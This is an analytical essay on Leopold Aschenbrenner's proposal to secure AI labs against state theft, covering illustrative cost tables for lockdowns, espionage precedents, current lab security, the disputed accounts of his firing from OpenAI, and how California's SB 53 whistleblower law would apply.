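If *q* is 0.3, a lockdown is justified when *p* exceeds 0.37, so it has to reduce the risk by only seven percentage points. The table gives the lowest *p* that would justify a lockdown at other costs. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

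| Share of the edge lost to the slowdown | If *q* is 5% | If *q* is 30% | If *q* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37% | 64% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 51% | 72% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 65% | 80% |

The same arithmetic can compare the two tiers. Suppose that a government project cuts the risk to 5 percent but gives up half the edge. On average it preserves 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 percent of the edge. A private lockdown that gives up 10 percent of the edge and leaves a 30 percent risk does better, preserving 63 percent. If China tries harder and the risk under the private lockdown rises to 60 percent, the lockdown preserves only 36 percent, less than the government project. These numbers fit Aschenbrenner's plan of starting with private measures and bringing in the government as Chinese spying intensifies.

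The model overstates the case for a lockdown in two ways. First, a prolonged 10 percent slowdown uses up more than 10 percent of the lead. Each year it loses 1.2 months of progress, or 17 percent of a seven-month lead. With *q* at 0.3, the threshold for *p* rises to 42 percent after one year and 54 percent after two. Second, theft would probably leave some of the lead intact, because the thief would still lack American chips. If half the lead survived, the original threshold would rise from 37 to 47 percent. The first tier still looks worthwhile if it prevents a fair share of thefts, but the case for the second tier depends much more on how hard China is trying to steal from the labs.

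Even a lockdown that benefits the country can hurt a company that adopts it, because the company slows down while its competitors carry on. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He doesn't say how to make every lab accept the delay, but his argument suggests a need for common rules. He adds, plausibly, that gradual changes would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown just before superintelligence.

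### Foreign researchers, spies and sabotage

The slowdown could be much larger than 10 percent if a lockdown drove away foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company needed the best minds working on AI and had to find ways to handle the risks that came with them.

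Aschenbrenner calls for vetting and monitoring, not a ban on foreigners. The strictest checks could be limited to the dozens of people who need the full details of a breakthrough, which answers part of the objection. But security clearances for secret government work normally require American citizenship, and the second tier would require clearances for *all* research staff. Unless the government made exceptions, the labs would lose many of their best people, some to Chinese competitors.

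The Manhattan Project shows that clearances can also fail. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos, its bomb laboratory, despite army guards and censored mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. So did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, which suggests that nationality is a poor guide to loyalty.

Secrecy still kept the design from Germany and Japan. But Aschenbrenner leaves out the spies when he uses the bomb project as his model of secrecy imposed "just in time". Their spying is the closest precedent for the threat he describes, a rival state that makes one secret its top priority.

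A government project might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate them. The sabotage would start with spying and cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centres. The three expect this threat to deter any country from racing for superintelligence, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. A secret American programme in a fortified desert compound would be easy to spot and would look like a bid for supremacy.

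They too want to keep weights away from terrorists and rogue states, so their objection barely applies to the first tier. It applies to the second if the government combines secrecy with an open attempt to win. Aschenbrenner could reply that private data centres are just as easy to sabotage, as Gladstone AI's report suggests, and that guards and isolation would help against saboteurs as well as thieves. But those measures would not stop a missile. They would also make it harder for China to see what the United States was building, and China may then assume the worst.

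### What the labs do now

By November 2026 the leading companies had adopted much of the first tier. Constantin, drawing on Financial Times reporting, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff, and says it vets them strictly and limits their access. Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter.

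With these measures, the labs no longer fit Aschenbrenner's 2024 description of almost no vetting or internal barriers. But the measures fall short of the second tier, and OpenAI already had some of them when the Hacktron researchers got in.

The companies' formal promises mostly don't cover attacks by the most capable states. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its model weights in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that singled out the company. The protections Google DeepMind recommends are also not strong enough to stop a state's top-priority operation.

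In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The delay will probably take little from the seven-month national lead, because smaller experiments are continuing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

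## The firing from OpenAI and the two accounts of it

Before Aschenbrenner published his case for securing the labs, he argued it inside OpenAI, and he says this contributed to his firing. OpenAI denies that. Nearly all the detail comes from the interview he gave Patel when the essays came out, and he had a reason to tell the story because it supported his essay about how badly the labs neglect security.

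### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new "superalignment" team in 2023. That year he wrote an internal memo on the company's security, which he thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and says most of them found it helpful.

A few weeks later, OpenAI had what Aschenbrenner calls a major security incident. He doesn't describe it, but it worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had started pressing them about security. HR gave him an official warning. He says someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admits that he may not have been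 at his most diplomatic.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff signed a letter calling for the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign, though he says he was pressured to. He agreed that the board had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace it. He also pressed the leadership to keep OpenAI's public commitments, and asked whether the company should work with dictatorships to build the infrastructure for AGI. This doesn't seem to have hurt him at first, since he says OpenAI promoted him a few months before firing him.

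In spring 2024 a lawyer took him aside for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked what he thought about AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. Other questions were about what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues, went through his digital files and fired him. By his account, it gave four grounds:

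- He had leaked confidential information by sending a planning document to three outside researchers.
- He already had a warning over the security memo.
- He had not been forthcoming during the investigation, because at first he couldn't remember who had received the document.
- He had engaged on policy in a way the company disliked, by telling outsiders, one of them at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

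The planning document covered the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. It had taken a day to write and was more than six months old by then. Aschenbrenner says that staff sent such ideas to outside researchers all the time. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document, and outsiders could not open its link to internal slides. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the company had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

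That reply addresses only half of the line. The four-year plan was public, but Aschenbrenner does not say that OpenAI had published anything about timelines for preparedness. Still, if this line was the most sensitive part of the document, the document would have been of little use to a spy.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares become theirs. He says the company still offered him the shares, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed an exit agreement, but that he refused. He thinks that if he had signed, he quite possibly could not have given the interview.

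### OpenAI's replies

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It relied on one unnamed person and could not establish what the two had leaked. Silicon UK, summarising the article, added that the firings followed an internal investigation.

Izmailov's firing makes it less likely that the memo was the whole explanation, because he is not known to have written one. But his firing also fits the idea that OpenAI was retaliating over past conflicts. Izmailov had spent time on the safety team, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

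After the interview came out in June, OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois gave the New York Times a three-sentence statement, which Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* quotes in full. She said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his descriptions of its security and of one incident in particular, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined".

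### Three claims about the memo

It is easy to run together three different claims about the firing. Bourgeois's statement clearly contradicts only one of them.

| Claim | OpenAI's statement | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The memo caused the firing: OpenAI investigated him because of it | Denies it | The lawyer's instructions, and messages showing who opened the investigation and why |
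| The memo turned a warning into a firing: the leak alone would have earned him a warning | Leaves it open | The written warning, the dismissal letter and any notes of the meeting |
| The leak was a pretext: OpenAI did not really think the document was a serious breach | Does not mention the leak | The document as he sent it, the rules on sharing at the time, and what happened to others who shared similar documents |

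Aschenbrenner's most specific claim is that OpenAI fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. He says OpenAI told him so when it dismissed him. When Patel asked whether the problem was that he had shared the memo with the board, he answered that the problem was the warning he had received for the memo. His claim could be true even if OpenAI sincerely regarded the planning document as a leak.

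Aschenbrenner's account could be true even if Bourgeois was being honest when she denied that his concerns led to the firing. OpenAI may have objected to his taking the concerns to the board rather than to the concerns themselves, and then counted the warning against him as it would any earlier offence. Patel suggested a similar defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but found it odd for the personnel department to treat the board as an adversary, since the board is supposed to check that OpenAI is following its mission.

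The order of events is the best evidence that the leak was a pretext. According to Aschenbrenner, the lawyer asked about his loyalty first, and OpenAI found the document only when it searched his files. If so, the document cannot have been the reason for the investigation. But OpenAI may have been looking into a different leak, and a company can take a breach seriously even if it was found by accident.

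### The wrong security incident

Many readers of the press coverage probably took the "major security incident" to be a hack that the New York Times reported in July 2024. According to the story, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

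The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, went further, writing that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo. Morris also wrote that the alleged leak was to journalists, whereas Aschenbrenner says the document went to researchers.

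The dates in the two accounts don't match. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already working at OpenAI, but OpenAI says it had dealt with the forum breach before he joined. According to a note at the end of Patel's transcript, an item the page used to link to was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Star's version of the Times story leaves out the sentence about when he joined, so its readers had no way to notice the mismatch.

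Confusing the two incidents helps OpenAI. If Aschenbrenner was reacting to the forum breach, the board already knew about it and he had less reason to bypass the leadership. But if he was reacting to a later incident, the fact that OpenAI had told the board about the forum breach doesn't weaken his reason for doing so.

The later incident still seems to be unidentified. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former board members testified about Altman's honesty in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But nothing identifying the incident has turned up in coverage of the trial, or in coverage of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of the company. Without knowing what happened, outsiders cannot judge whether it justified taking the memo to the board.

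The forum breach supports part of Aschenbrenner's wider argument. The hacker took conversations about how OpenAI's technology works, and Aschenbrenner thought protecting such secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. If the executives were right about who the hacker was, the breach also shows that someone without a state's resources could get these secrets.

### The right to warn

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, reviewed the firing in *OpenAI #8*. He warned readers that they were hearing only one side, but concluded that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, OpenAI had gone on a "fishing expedition" and the leak was at best a pretext. He gave some weight to the company's failure to deny anything for over a week. That is weak evidence, since employers often refuse to discuss why they fired someone, and Bourgeois's denial came later. His summary also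 makes OpenAI look worse than the interview does by saying that the company did not respond to the memo. Aschenbrenner said that most of the people he first showed it to, including some leaders, had found it helpful.

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published his essays, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies released an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks of AI were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to:

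- stop banning criticism, and stop threatening the shares of people who criticise them;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the company backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo already owned his shares, unlike Aschenbrenner, who turned down shares he had not yet earned.

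Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and had become its chief futurist by May 2026 (The American Bazaar, 2026), thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but argued that publishing a lab's confidential information could be dangerous and that the letter's proposals would let safety staff do so whenever they saw fit. He wrote that the labs had let their staff talk freely about the dangers of AI on the understanding that staff would not break confidences. If staff abandoned that understanding, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

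Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, pointed out that the public has no good way to know whether a company is keeping its safety promises, and that an employee who sees it break one may have nobody else to tell. Mowshowitz supported the first three requests but thought the last went too far, though not as far as Achiam feared.

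Achiam's objection is reasonable where employees publish secrets. It applies to the planning document but not to Aschenbrenner's memo, which went to OpenAI's own directors. Sharing the planning document also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's essay, since a company that followed "Lock Down the Labs" would not let employees decide which planning documents to email to outsiders. Aschenbrenner's defence that everyone at OpenAI shared documents this way is also evidence for his complaint that the labs were careless.

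### Would California law protect the memo now?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees for certain disclosures. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), would protect a memo like Aschenbrenner's only if its author, recipients and contents all qualified.

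Aschenbrenner could probably qualify as a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model when this causes death or injury, and his team was working on how to keep models under control.

It is less certain that the memo's recipients qualify. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Board members should count as having authority over Aschenbrenner because the board oversees the whole company, but the statute does not list directors. Most of the colleagues who saw the memo first would not qualify.

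The contents are the main difficulty. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals one of two things, the first being a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

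Theft by China is not on that list, but the definition covers how a company stores a model, so a memo could qualify if it explained, for instance, how stolen weights might lead to a biological attack. A warning that the United States would lose its lead through theft would not qualify. A warning about algorithmic secrets probably would not either, because a thief would use them to build a different model.

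The other protected subject is a violation of the act itself. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights. An employee who showed that OpenAI was breaking its own security promises would be protected without having to predict a catastrophe. But companies write their own frameworks, and mostly do not promise to keep out the most capable states. An employee who complained in a memo that security was too weak to stop those states would therefore not be reporting a violation.

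If the memo did qualify, Aschenbrenner would have a strong case. He would need to show only that it was a "contributing factor" in his firing, not that the leak was a pretext. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That would be very hard if it really told him that he would have received a warning had it not been for the memo.

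He could also reduce the risk by using the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to set up. The company must update the employee monthly and pass disclosures to its officers and directors at least quarterly. The same limits on subject matter apply, but the employee needs only a good-faith belief.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that SB 53 covers too few employees and sets the bar for harm too high. She also notes that it does not specify a right to back pay or damages. She prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover all employees and contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses. Aschenbrenner's memo fits those terms much better than it fits SB 53's.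 But Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass such protections in August 2026.

SB 53 would not protect the disclosure of the planning document, because it went to researchers outside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI on a dispute that resembles Aschenbrenner's. Bullock says he knows of no law that protects such disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

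In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

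Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Korbak is right, his case shows a gap in SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not protect employees from retaliation for what they tell those assessors.
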